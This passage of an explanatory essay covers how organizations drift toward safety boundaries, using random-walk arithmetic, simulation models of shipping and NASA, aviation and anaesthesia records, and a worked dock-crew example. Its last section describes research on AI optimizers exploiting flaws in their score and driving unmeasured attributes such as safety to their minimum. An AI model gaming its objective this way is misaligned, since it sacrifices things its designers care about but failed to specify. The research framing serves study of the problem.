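A *random walk* is a quantity that changes by a partly random amount at each step, starting from where the last step ended. Suppose the courier's usual following distance is 10 metres longer than the safety boundary requires, so her margin is m = 10 metres. Her schedule shortens the distance by an average of d = 0.1 metres a month. Changes in her habits unrelated to the schedule also lengthen or shorten it, by a typical amount (the standard deviation) of s = 1 metre a month. Only lasting changes count, so the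 model ignores the effect of one wet afternoon.

The random changes cancel out on average, so she loses d metres of margin a month on average. By the time she crosses the boundary she has lost m metres in total. The mean time to crossing is therefore

m / d = 10 / 0.1 = 100 months

Individual cases vary widely around this mean. If the random changes follow a bell curve, half of all couriers in her position cross within 68 months and one in ten within 24 months, while one in nine takes more than 200 months. These figures are based on her habits shifting continuously, but monthly shifts would change them only slightly.

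Even a manager who could measure a courier's distance from the edge exactly would struggle to notice the push. After 100 months the push has moved her 10 metres closer on average, but random changes alone would typically have moved her √100 = 10 metres in either direction. The push's total effect reaches twice the typical random movement only after 400 months, long after the average courier has crossed.

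Electrical engineers can use the same ratio where they can calculate the distance and the speed. After a fault on a power grid, the equipment must cut off the faulty part before the generators fall out of step, and it has less time as the load rises. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) found that, in a simulated network, equipment that takes 100 milliseconds to do this would be too slow once the load reached about 1.43 times its starting level. If the load grew by 1 per cent of that starting level each month, the operators would have 43 months. Until then, a check of the grid's present state would show no problem. Most organizations cannot do this calculation because they know neither their distance from the boundary nor how fast they are approaching it.

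### When the push is away from the boundary

Suppose the depot hires another driver and the courier's average distance now grows by r = 0.1 metres a month. A run of bad months can still take her over the boundary before her margin has grown much.

To lose 10 metres, she must first lose five and then lose another five from there. Her future changes don't depend on how she got there, so the chance of losing 10 metres is the chance of losing five, multiplied by itself. Any chance that behaves this way has the form exp(−km), where k is a constant. Her chance today must also equal the average of her possible chances after next month's change. For a bell curve, this requires kr = k²s²/2, so k = 2r/s². The chance that she ever crosses is

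exp(−2rm/s²) = exp(−2) = 13.5 per cent

Doubling either the margin or the push away from the boundary would reduce the chance to 1.8 per cent. Doubling the random variation would raise it to 61 per cent. The bigger jumps in a hospital that has gone solid are therefore dangerous even if its average position stays the same.

If there is no push either way, r is zero and the formula gives a chance of 1, so she is certain to cross eventually. But half of such couriers are still safe after 18 years, and one in ten after 500. The table shows the percentage chance that she has crossed at least once.

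| Average push | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 metres a month toward the boundary | 10 | 74 | over 99 | 100 |
| None | 4 | 36 | 68 | 100 |
| 0.1 metres a month away from the boundary | 1 | 10 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The push toward or away from the safety boundary is only a tenth of the normal monthly variation. Over two years it makes little difference to most couriers, but over ten years three in four cross the boundary if the push is toward it, compared with one in ten if the push is away from it.

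### Fixed standards and moving standards

Corrections usually grow stronger the further people stray from a standard. Suppose the depot's standard is the original distance, with its 10 metres of margin, and each month a supervisor gets the courier to recover a tenth of any shortfall. The schedule still takes away 0.1 metres a month. The two effects balance when she is 1 metre short, because a tenth of 1 metre is 0.1. If the supervisor recovers a fraction c of the shortfall each month, her average margin settles at

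m − d/c

The pressure now reduces her margin by 1 metre in total instead of 1 metre every ten months. The supervision also stops random changes from accumulating, so her margin varies around 9 metres with a standard deviation of about 2.3, and she spends about one month in 23,000 past the boundary. If the supervision is weaker and she recovers only a fiftieth of the shortfall each month, her margin averages 5 metres and varies so much that she is past the boundary for about one month in six.

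Now suppose that the supervisor judges her by recent practice, and that each month the standard moves a fraction a = 0.1 of the way toward her current distance. The shortfall settles at d/(a + c), or half a metre. Recovering a tenth of that each month makes up for only half of the push, and the other half goes on reducing her margin at a rate of

d × a/(a + c) = 0.05 metres a month

Ignoring random changes, her margin runs out after about 195 months instead of 100. Stronger supervision would slow the loss further but could not stop it while the standard keeps moving. The supervisor's records would look reassuring throughout, because on average she is never more than half a metre short of the current standard. Similarly, when Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed in January 2000, the aircraft's next end-play check was not yet due, because the airline had lengthened the interval in 1996.

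The calculation optimistically assumes that this standard rises after a cautious month as readily as it falls after a careless one. In the process that Cook and Rasmussen describe, people relax the accepted limit after crossing it without harm. If nobody tightens it again, random variation will loosen it even without schedule pressure.

### Morrison and Wears's model of Rasmussen

The random walk treats the push as constant. In organizations, the push depends partly on what has happened so far. Researchers often study such feedback with *system dynamics*, in which they describe a system as a set of quantities that influence one another and use a computer to calculate step by step how these change. Oliva and Sterman's model of the loan centre uses this method.

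Morrison and Wears applied the method to Rasmussen's diagram in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues at Kobe University later extended the model to shipping in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (2022), which also describes the original model. Morrison and Wears reduced the diagram to one vertical scale on which higher means safer. The safety boundary is at the bottom, with the accepted limit above it and the operating point above that. A single efficiency boundary at the top represents both economic failure and excessive workload. The operating point makes temporary moves toward danger, called excursions.

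Two feedback loops restrain the operating point. When it nears the accepted limit, safety pressure rises and moves it back up, and when it nears the efficiency boundary, efficiency pressure moves it back down. If the limit and the boundary were both fixed, the operating point would stay between them, much like the courier with a fixed standard.

But in the model, both the accepted limit and the efficiency boundary move. When an excursion crosses the accepted limit without an accident, people lower the limit. The operating point is then further from the limit, so safety pressure weakens and the operating point falls, which makes further crossings likely. After a period of cheaper operation without an accident, managers come to expect the lower cost. This moves the efficiency boundary, which raises efficiency pressure and pushes the operating point down again.

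Morrison and Wears ran the model in a variety of scenarios, and it reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described. The simulated organization drifted until it was "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. The simulations show that Rasmussen's argument is coherent, since these loops can produce drift even if nobody decides to accept more danger. But the simulations are not evidence that hospitals or airlines contain such loops, because Morrison and Wears built the model from Rasmussen's description.

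### Ships whose managers cannot see the crew

Nizar and colleagues separated workload from efficiency to represent a shipping company in which managers ashore set budgets and schedules while the crew does the work at sea. Some companies, for example, save money by sailing without a third mate, which leaves more work for everyone else. In the model, tired crews look for shortcuts, which make the excursions larger. Crews often don't tell managers about these shortcuts, so managers may believe the ship is operating further from the boundary than it is.

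The model has two versions, one of a company whose managers see only part of the excursions and one of a company whose managers see all of them and take them into account when setting safety and efficiency pressure. An accident occurs whenever an excursion crosses the safety boundary. Each version was run 100 times for each of four periods.

| Simulated period | Mean accidents, managers see part | Mean accidents, managers see all |
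|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 |

Over 15 years, the better-informed company had 41 per cent fewer accidents. That difference is much too large to come from the random numbers in the program, though the difference after one year might.

The table also suggests that drift in this model soon stops. Subtracting each row from the next gives about 0.9 accidents a year from the second year onward for the poorly informed company, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for the other. Both companies apparently become somewhat less safe early on, then stay at a steady level of risk.

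These numbers are not estimates for real ships. Nizar and colleagues measured safety on an arbitrary scale without units, assumed the values, and did not fit the model to any company's records. Different values could have produced three or thirty accidents in 15 years. They say they aimed to predict patterns of behaviour rather than particular values, and that future studies should use actual data.

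The 41 per cent also depends on the simulation's assumption that managers who learn of a crew's shortcuts use the information to adjust the pressure on the ship. Real managers can see a deviation and accept it, as NASA's did with the burnt seals, or fail to act on it, as the aviation authorities did over the Potomac. Visibility would have a smaller benefit in a model where managers sometimes responded that way, so the result is better read as an estimate of what visibility might achieve when managers are willing to act.

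### A model of safety at NASA

After the loss of Columbia, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a more elaborate simulation, described in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005). They began with a few feedback loops. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more. Success and solved problems also made people complacent, and complacency and budget cuts reduced safety efforts. Accidents usually took years to follow, so the cuts appeared harmless. In the simulation, risk rose and fell in long cycles, and climbed unnoticed while the programme looked successful. Dulac and colleagues concluded that a programme's safety needs close examination at those times.

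They then built a larger model from nine parts, including the ageing of the shuttles, the skills of the safety staff, the launch rate and the way NASA learned from incidents. They tested the parts separately before joining them. For example, the part that allocates money to safety had to keep spending constant when there was no pressure from budgets or schedules.

In the larger model, NASA could hand more work to contractors with little change in risk until it could no longer oversee them properly. Beyond that tipping point, risk rose sharply. An analyst who looked only at the early years of contracting would have found no sign of danger.

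NASA then asked the researchers to help assess its new Independent Technical Authority, a group of engineers who made safety decisions outside the budget and schedule pressure of the projects. They ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30 per cent. In more than 75 per cent of the runs, the authority quickly became effective, declined slowly as complacency set in, and then kept risk low for a long time. In one typical run, the first serious incident or accident came after about 71 years.

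In the other runs, the authority had too few resources or too little support, and lost influence early. When accidents followed, managers put more money into safety, but by then the engineers had too little credibility to use it well. The engineers were overwhelmed with problems and issued more waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. Unlike the courier's supervisor, who recovered the same fraction of the shortfall however bad things got, NASA could lose its ability to correct problems, so a moderate loss of support could lead to a large rise in risk.

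Dulac and colleagues used the simulation to look for early warnings of rising risk. Waivers were a poor warning because they accumulated only after risk had begun to climb quickly. The number of incidents under investigation responded sooner. The researchers also suggested watching whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, because employees quickly sense which jobs carry prestige. The engineers who supplied much of the authority's information still worked for the projects and were open to pressure from them, a weakness that resembles the dependence Vaughan found in the readiness reviews before Challenger.

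The 75 per cent is a share of simulated runs, not an estimate of the real authority's chance of success. Dulac and colleagues chose both the range of 30 per cent and the equations, and varying the numbers cannot reveal a feedback loop missing from the model. Their sources also included the reports on Challenger and Columbia, so the model's resemblance to NASA's history is not an independent test. *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, by Dulac, Owens and colleagues, describes a later project with a firmer basis. The researchers interviewed 44 people at NASA, used public data on budgets and staff, and wrote down what each part of the model should do before they tested it.

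### What simulations can establish

Pressure toward danger is built into all these models, but their outcomes differ. The courier's margin shrinks until she crosses the boundary, the simulated shipping companies settle at a steady accident rate, and risk in the simple NASA model rises and falls. Only measurements of real organizations could show which pattern is common.

*The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, a study of operators and their regulators, shows how much depends on the choice of equation. Its supplement, *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, sets out 30 equations with 43 adjustable values. In the equation for drift, an operator's safety level O falls each month by

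(P* − P)/P* × O/T

P is current productivity, P* is the productivity target, and a larger T means slower drift. A plant 5 per cent below its target, with T at 50 months, loses 0.1 per cent of its current safety level each month. Drift slows as productivity approaches the target and stops when it reaches it. But if managers raised the target whenever the plant came close, as would be expected from the law of stretched systems, drift would continue. Productivity in these equations depends only on how often ordinary failures interrupt the plant, so cutting safety never closes the productivity gap that prompts the cuts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cut corners because it works.

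A simulation can test whether a set of assumptions is consistent and whether it produces the behaviour its builders claim. Verbal theories often fail this test because people are bad at working out how several feedback loops behave together. A simulation can also show which assumptions matter most, which helps researchers decide what to measure first. Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, built a general model of safety in organizations and found that it is dangerous to rely too heavily on enforcing existing rules after an accident without asking why people broke them. They also found that production pressure can impair learning however openly people communicate.

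An organization cannot use a simulation to find its safety boundary, or to estimate how many months it has left, unless somebody has measured how far away the boundary is and how fast the organization is drifting toward it. A simulation also cannot show that its own assumptions are true. George Richardson, a system dynamics researcher at the University at Albany, points out that some of the classic tests for building confidence in such models work poorly when the models have not been calibrated closely to data. A model with 43 adjustable values can probably match many different histories, so matching one accident is weak evidence that the model is right.

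*Visualizing healthcare system variability and resilience* starts from data instead, using records of patients' movements after discharge to show how the Swedish psychiatric clinic's work varied over time. Such records could supply the d and s of a random walk, but estimating m would also require knowing at what point patients start to come to harm.

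## What holds systems back from the boundary

Commercial flying has become much safer even though airlines have competed on price for decades, and more fiercely since the United States stopped regulating fares and routes in 1978. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that cost pressure moves organizations toward accidents.

### Half a century of safer flying

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jan Reig Torra calculated a passenger's risk of dying each time they board a commercial flight in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024). MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their worldwide figures, which include deaths from deliberate attacks.

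| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying was 39 times lower at the end of the period than at the start. It fell by about 7 per cent a year, or roughly half every decade. Fortune (2025) notes that the decline did not slow even as flying became very safe.

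Official figures since 2022 have varied more from year to year, because a few accidents now determine each year's total. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, reports that the accident rate for scheduled flights by larger aircraft rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025), and its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports a fall to 2.2 in 2025. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four between 2024 and 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes two-thirds of the 2025 deaths to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad. Over longer periods, the risk is still falling. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

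Barnett suggests several reasons for the long improvement, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB, though the paper did not set out to test them. In Rasmussen's terms, better equipment moves the safety boundary outward, while training and regulation push airlines back from it. An airline can therefore drift while its passengers get safer. If technology and training cut the risk by 10 per cent a year and cost pressure adds 3 per cent, the total risk falls by about 7 per cent a year, as it did. Nobody could detect the drift from that total alone. Alaska Airlines lengthened its greasing intervals during these decades, and Rose's and Madsen's studies linked airline profits to accidents in the same industry.

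Even so, the record rules out a strong reading of Rasmussen's model, in which competition normally pushes a whole industry toward accidents. For fifty years, something outweighed whatever pressure the airlines were under. If his model allows an industry either to move toward accidents or to be held back, it predicts very little until somebody can say when the restraints are stronger than the pressure.

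Anaesthesia in France, like aviation, became safer while its workload grew. Grimaud (2006), in *Management of Anaesthetic Risk*, reports that the number of procedures rose from three million to eight million a year in two decades, and that the patients were also sicker. Yet deaths fell from one in 13,000 procedures to one in 145,000, or from about 230 a year to about 55.

### Accidents seen backwards

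Most of the evidence for drift comes from accident investigations, so the cases are chosen by the outcome they are meant to explain. Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable. Surfing Complexity's *The perils of outcome-based analysis* (2024) illustrates it with a lottery in which everyone in an organization has to buy a ticket every week and the prizes are disasters. Managers study how earlier "winners" picked their numbers and warn everyone else against those methods, without looking at how the other players picked theirs.

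Suppose 900 out of 1,000 chemical plants have lengthened their maintenance intervals in the past ten years, and this has made no difference to safety. If ten plants explode, investigators will find longer intervals at about nine of them, and the reports on those plants can describe a plausible path from saving money to the explosion. The investigators would have to visit the other 990 plants to learn that about nine in ten of those had also lengthened their intervals.

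Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge what came before it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described historical events to participants and told some of them how the events had ended. Those participants thought that ending had been more likely than the others did. An investigator who knows about a crash may similarly see a series of ordinary decisions as a slide toward it. The starting point an investigator chooses also affects how large a change looks. Alaska Airlines' greasing interval grew fivefold measured from 1987, but less than fourfold measured from 1985.

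Dekker, in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, accepts that hindsight biases investigators, who are seldom present when the events happen. He recommends using many different sources to reconstruct how the people involved saw their situation at the time. This makes the account of an accident fairer, but it doesn't supply the missing comparison group, because even a complete reconstruction of what everyone at the ten exploded plants was thinking would include no information about the other 990.

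Defenders of the drift theory can give a better answer with evidence that doesn't start from accidents. The studies of mines and hospital wards included sites whether or not anything terrible had happened there, but they measured the effect of pressure rather than a slow change in practice. Rasmussen's argument also implies that a safeguard should wear away if it takes effort and brings no visible benefit. Researchers can test this without waiting for an accident by tracking a new safeguard over time.

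### One rule over one year

In *Violations and migrations in health care* (2006), Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues applied the idea of migration to deliberate rule-breaking in medicine. Two of them, de Saint Maurice and Auroy, also tracked a single rule for a year on the ward where they worked as anaesthetists, at the Percy military teaching hospital in France. They published the results with colleagues in 2010.

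In 2004 the ward's chief anaesthetist began requiring the anaesthetist who visited a patient the day before an operation to write down which drugs to start the anaesthesia with, how to maintain it and how to keep the patient's airway open. The notes were for whoever was in the operating theatre the next day, who might be a different anaesthetist. All the staff signed the protocol. Only the two investigators knew that anyone was checking the files, and nobody sent reminders.

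The investigators examined the files of 717 patients from four periods of two or three weeks. Before the rule, anaesthetists recorded 62 per cent of the required items on average. Just after the rule was introduced, they recorded 78 per cent, and six months later only slightly less. Between six and twelve months the figure dropped sharply, and recording of the drugs that start anaesthesia fell almost to its original level.

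Anaesthetists were more likely to follow the rule for the first operation of the day, which was usually the most complex, and less likely to follow it for unscheduled surgery. After a year they were also neglecting it more often before Monday operations. The visits for those took place on Sunday, when one anaesthetist had to see all of Monday's patients and deal with emergencies. Once, an anaesthetist refused to come back on a Sunday to see a patient who had arrived late and was not in critical condition. The staff discussed the refusal and concluded that the rule was not absolutely necessary. Of the four doctors the investigators compared, one never adopted the rule, two lapsed and one followed it throughout.

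This study is unusual because it began before anyone knew the outcome and used written records of what people did. But it covers one ward and a handful of doctors, with no similar ward for comparison. It also found no movement toward danger. Practice returned to about where it had started, and none of the recorded complications were related to the rule. The staff may have been right that the rule wasn't worth the trouble. De Saint Maurice and his colleagues suggest that a hospital under pressure may do better without rules of small benefit, because neglect of minor rules could spread to important ones, but they did not measure whether it spread.

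French anaesthesia had become about ten times safer in the years before this rule faded, so a field can become safer even as people stop following some of its rules. Amalberti and colleagues argue that frequent violations may be a sign of high safety, because people can only violate rules where rules and safeguards exist. Counting broken rules is therefore a poor way to measure how close an organization is to the boundary.

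### Everyday injuries, crashes and catastrophes

Rasmussen thought that the right way to control a hazard depends on how often it does harm. He observed that a mature society accepts larger accidents only if they are correspondingly rarer, so an accident with ten times the loss should happen about a tenth as often. He divided hazards into three classes on this basis.

| Hazard | Examples | How people learn to control it |
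|---|---|---|
| Frequent small accidents | Injuries at work | They count injuries and see whether the number falls |
| Infrequent accidents of medium size | Aircraft and train crashes, hotel fires | They investigate the latest accident and improve the design |
| Very rare catastrophes | Nuclear meltdown | They predict how an accident could happen, build several independent defences and check each one |

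The classes differ in how quickly anyone would notice a doubling of the risk. If a company with 1,000 workers went from its usual 40 injuries a year to 80, its managers would know within months. IATA, which also counts some unscheduled flights, recorded eight fatal airline accidents in 2025. A rise to 16 a year would soon be obvious to the industry, though no single airline could detect it from its own record. If 100 chemical plants each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, doubling that chance would mean an average of one catastrophe every 50 years instead of every 100, and nobody would be able to tell.

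Drift should therefore be worst where accidents are rarest, because experience gives people the least reason to correct it. This prediction is plausible but hard to test because catastrophes are rare. It would help explain aviation's safety record, since crashes worldwide have been frequent enough for engineers and regulators to keep learning from them. As flying gets safer, they have fewer crashes to learn from. According to MIT News, only seven accidents killed passengers from 2018 to 2022 across the two groups of countries with the best safety records.

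People can also wrongly apply what they learn from one class of hazard to another. After the Texas City explosion, an independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker examined BP's American refineries. It found that the company had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

To prevent catastrophes, Rasmussen recommended monitoring the defences, as managers could do at the chemical plant by counting the alarms at the tank. Staff can then compare how often each valve or alarm fails with the rate the designers assumed.

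### Margins that people spend

The most obvious protection is a wider safety margin, but Rasmussen expected people to use up the extra margin. Suppose the depot gives the courier a van with anti-lock brakes, which let her steer while braking hard by keeping the wheels from locking. She is safer if she drives as before, but she may return to her old margin if she drives faster on wet roads because the van feels steadier.

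In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and colleagues compared taxis in a Munich fleet, some with anti-lock brakes and others, otherwise the same, with ordinary ones. The fleet had 747 accidents over three years, and the taxis with anti-lock brakes had at least their share. Observers rode in the taxis without knowing which brakes were fitted, and found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

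The psychologist Gerald Wilde explained results like this by *risk homeostasis*, the theory that people have a level of risk they are content with and adjust their behaviour until they perceive that level. The theory does not hold everywhere, though it implies that safety devices do no good unless they also change how much risk people want. A 2009 evaluation by the US road safety agency found that anti-lock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes but reduced car crashes overall by about 6 per cent. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that deaths fell when American states made seat belts compulsory, with no clear sign that belted drivers became less careful.

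Rasmussen's version of the theory is narrower and fits these findings better. He thought drivers respond to how the vehicle behaves near the limit of control, not to an abstract quantity called risk. A driver feels anti-lock brakes whenever he brakes hard and can use them to drive faster, but a seat belt doesn't change how the car handles. So a safety margin should last longer if people can't feel it or can't use it to get more done. A freed hospital bed is less likely to last as a margin because staff can fill it with another patient.

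He also warned that an improvement can leave people worse off if it gives them less room to recover. Suppose the courier's new van grips the road perfectly up to a higher speed and then slides without warning. It no longer makes the small skids that she used to notice and slow down for, so if she uses the extra margin to drive faster, she is in more danger than before.

### Campaigns that stop

Rasmussen credited campaigns for a "safety culture" with much of the high level of industrial safety in his time, but he expected that the campaigning would have to continue indefinitely. Some evidence from hospitals suggests that the gains fade once a campaign stops. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* reports how many operations had a checklist on file in the months after staff were trained. The number fell from 41 out of 46 (89 per cent) in May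 2012 to seven out of 38 (18 per cent) in November. However, the researchers could count only the paper forms they found, and they left out 46 forms that had no date.

*Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* reports that checklist use fell from 42.5 to 29.4 per cent after a similar programme ended. Participants had worried about losing momentum without follow-up. The paper notes that this doesn't prove that ending the programme caused the decline.

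Other rules have lasted longer. *Implementing practice guidelines* discusses two surveys of anaesthetists at four Israeli medical centres, who had received international guidelines on hygiene for epidurals and similar procedures during labour. The share who said they always disinfected their hands and wore a mask rose from 33 per cent in 2006 to 58 per cent in 2009. Two surveys three years apart can't show whether the figure was higher in between, and people tend to describe their own habits generously. The same caution applies to *What drives compliance with COVID‐19 measures over time?*, which reports that people's ratings of their own compliance held steady for two rounds of a survey and fell in the third, but still averaged 8.44 out of 10.

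In all three rounds, people complied more if they feared severe illness and if they saw others following the rules. The anaesthetists at the Percy hospital soon lost both incentives, because they saw no harm from ignoring the rule and could see respected colleagues ignoring it.

### Making the boundary visible

Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to identify the boundary of safe operation, show it to the people who work near it and let them practise coping there. He thought this might even increase efficiency, since working close to a known boundary could be safer than keeping a large margin that shrinks unpredictably under pressure. A display in the courier's van that showed her actual gap and the gap she needed at that speed would let her use the spare distance without cutting into the distance she needed.

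*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work to AI, lists four conditions that anyone who controls a hazard must meet. The controller needs a goal that includes safety, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state and a correct model of how it behaves. Rasmussen wrote of the need for observation that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Over the Potomac, the FAA could have moved the helicopter route but was not observing how close the aircraft came, and the Army pilots had a wrong model of the protection the 200-foot limit gave them.

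Barnett's mention of collision-avoidance systems gives this remedy some support, since those systems warn pilots about a boundary they would otherwise not see. But Rasmussen described no trial of the remedy, and people may treat everything inside a visible limit as equally safe. When mechanics measured the worn nut on Alaska Airlines' jackscrew at exactly the permitted 0.040 inch, the limit became a reason to cancel its replacement. A displayed limit therefore has to be far enough inside the real boundary to allow for measurement errors and for any change before the next measurement.

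### Regulators, auditors and investigators

An airline that spends more on maintenance than its rivals may lose business to them. A regulator can remove much of this disadvantage by requiring the same standard of every airline. International figures are consistent with regulation having a large effect. In 2018–2022 the worst-performing group of countries had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the best-performing group. Airlines in both groups face cost pressure, so that pressure alone can't explain the gap. But the countries also differ in wealth, airports and aircraft, so the figures can't isolate the effect of regulation.

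In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Some of the difference is probably because careful airlines are more willing to join.

Regulators can be short of money and staff too. ICAO assesses how well each country oversees aviation safety, and the world average score was only 69 per cent in 2025. The weakest areas included keeping enough qualified technical staff and resolving safety problems that the authorities had already identified.

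Others can learn from an accident investigation only if the investigators finish their report. IATA found that states had completed 63 per cent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with international rules. The share was 19 per cent in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate in 2025. Elsewhere, a higher completion rate did not always go with a lower accident rate. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, completed 81 per cent of reports but had about twice the world's accident rate, while North Asia completed 67 per cent and had by far the lowest rate. Comparing regions is a weak test of whether investigations help, because an airline can learn from a report published on another continent.

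Shipping shows how outside control can fail. Rasmussen mapped the relations between organizations behind several supertanker and vehicle ferry accidents. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition had neutralized the insurers and national authorities that were supposed to restrain shipowners. The owners also influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships, and neither the owners nor the societies kept legislators properly informed. Ferry accidents belong to the same class as air crashes, which happen often enough to learn from, but someone independent also has to be able to act on the lessons.

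Regulators are also slow. According to Rasmussen, detailed safety rules in the United States typically took six to ten years to develop, during which the technology could change. American law therefore also gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. This duty still applies when technology changes, but critics worried that it was too loose and hard to enforce. It also leaves the details to managers who are under cost pressure themselves, so authorities tend to demand documents showing how a company meets the duty.

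### High-reliability organizations

Some organizations do dangerous work for long periods with few accidents. In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley began to study such *high-reliability organizations*, including US Navy aircraft carriers, and joined the crews on lengthy missions. Rasmussen reports that they found the same ship had a formal structure based on rank, another for emergencies and a third for busy periods. In busy periods, the crew's duties overlapped so much that one person could catch another's mistake.

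The researchers attributed the carriers' reliability to constant learning and to the crews' ability to organize themselves. They had expected the Navy's rapid staff turnover to be a handicap, but concluded that it helped. One possible reason is that newcomers still notice deviations that experienced colleagues have got used to, and that teaching newcomers forces crew members to explain why they do things a certain way.

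This evidence is limited because the researchers chose organizations that had succeeded, just as accident investigations start with failures. Less reliable organizations may also have overlapping duties and eager learners, so only a comparison could show whether these features prevent accidents. Safety researchers still disagree about the theory, and Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2016) examine the controversies between it and resilience engineering, a newer approach that studies how organizations adapt to surprises.

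Aircraft carriers are also protected from competition, the pressure that most worried Rasmussen. A navy doesn't lose customers to a rival that does the same job with a smaller crew. In a hospital or an airline, staff with overlapping duties provide slack, which a manager looking for savings could easily mistake for waste.

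## What a strong or persistent optimizer does to unmeasured safety

When a manager cuts slack, the effect on safety depends on what she cuts first. Suppose a dock crew works 100 hours a week. It spends 60 moving cargo and 30 on safety work such as inspecting the lifting gear, and it wastes 10 waiting for paperwork. The company rewards the crew's manager for cargo alone and sets no minimum for safety work. This is a case of *unmeasured safety*, meaning safety that affects neither the manager's objective nor any enforced limit.

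If she cuts the waste first, the crew's cargo time rises from 60 hours to 70 and safety work stays at 30. Anyone studying the dock during those months would conclude that efficiency doesn't reduce safety. Once the waste is gone, every extra hour of cargo work takes an hour from safety work. The crew has reached its *Pareto frontier*, where it can get more of one good only by giving up some of another.

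But waste can be harder to cut than safety work. The manager needs the customs office's cooperation to end the paperwork delays, but she can drop an inspection this afternoon. If she cuts the easy hours first, cargo time rises to 90 hours, safety work falls to zero and the ten wasted hours remain. If she trims everything except cargo by the same percentage, three-quarters of each hour she saves comes from safety, because safety work makes up 30 of the 40 hours. Slack therefore protects safety only when the manager happens to cut the waste first.

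Safety can be lost without anyone intending or even noticing it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which deals with AI systems, argues that an optimizer can exploit a flaw in its score without understanding the flaw. Suppose the company has ten crews and tells them all to copy whichever crew moved the most cargo last year. If that crew skipped inspections, the others will soon skip them too.

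### An accident worth 200 hours

Accidents also cost the company money, so the manager may count them. Suppose that with s hours of safety work a week, the chance of dropping a load that week is exp(−s/10), and that a dropped load costs as much as 200 hours of work. If the crew wastes nothing, the company's expected payoff, in hours, is

(100 − s) − 200 × exp(−s/10)

One more hour of safety work takes an hour away from cargo time and reduces the expected loss by about 20 × exp(−s/10) hours. The two amounts are equal when exp(−s/10) is 1/20, which gives s = 10 × ln 20, or about 30 hours. The risk is then 5 per cent a week and the payoff is about 60.

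Now suppose the manager thinks accidents are ten times rarer than they are. By her reckoning, the two balance when exp(−s/10) is 1/2, so she chooses about 7 hours. She again believes the risk is 5 per cent, but it is actually 50 per cent. She expects a payoff of 83, but the true payoff is −7.

| Hours of safety work | True weekly risk (%) | Payoff she expects | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | 49.9 | 48.7 |
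| 40 | 1.8 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| 30 | 5 | 69.0 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 14 | 77.3 | 52.9 |
| 10 | 37 | 82.6 | 16.4 |
| 6.9 | 50 | 83.1 | −6.9 |

Her error does no harm while she cuts from 50 hours to 30, because the company gains from those cuts. Most of the damage comes from the last cuts. Going from 10 hours to 7 raises her own estimate by less than half an hour but loses the company 23 hours. A manager with the same mistaken belief who lost interest and stopped at 20 hours would do far better. A smaller error would also do less damage. If she underestimated the risk by only a factor of two, she would choose 23 hours, and the company would lose just 3 hours compared with the best choice.

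### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked in general when it is harmful to optimize an objective that leaves something out. They had AI systems in mind and called the designer "the human" and the optimizer "the robot". *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already compared the designers of such systems to contract writers, who cannot foresee everything that will matter.

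In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The robot's objective rises with some of these attributes and ignores at least one. All of the attributes draw on a shared resource, so increasing any of them uses some of it up, and each has a lowest possible value. The robot has unlimited time and gets as close as it can to the highest possible value of its objective, which they call "complete optimization".

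Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective ignores ends up at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the dock crew settled with five hours of safety work left. The manager could still raise her objective by moving one of those hours to cargo, which contradicts the assumption of complete optimization. The same argument applies to any ignored attribute, because lowering it always frees some of the shared resource.

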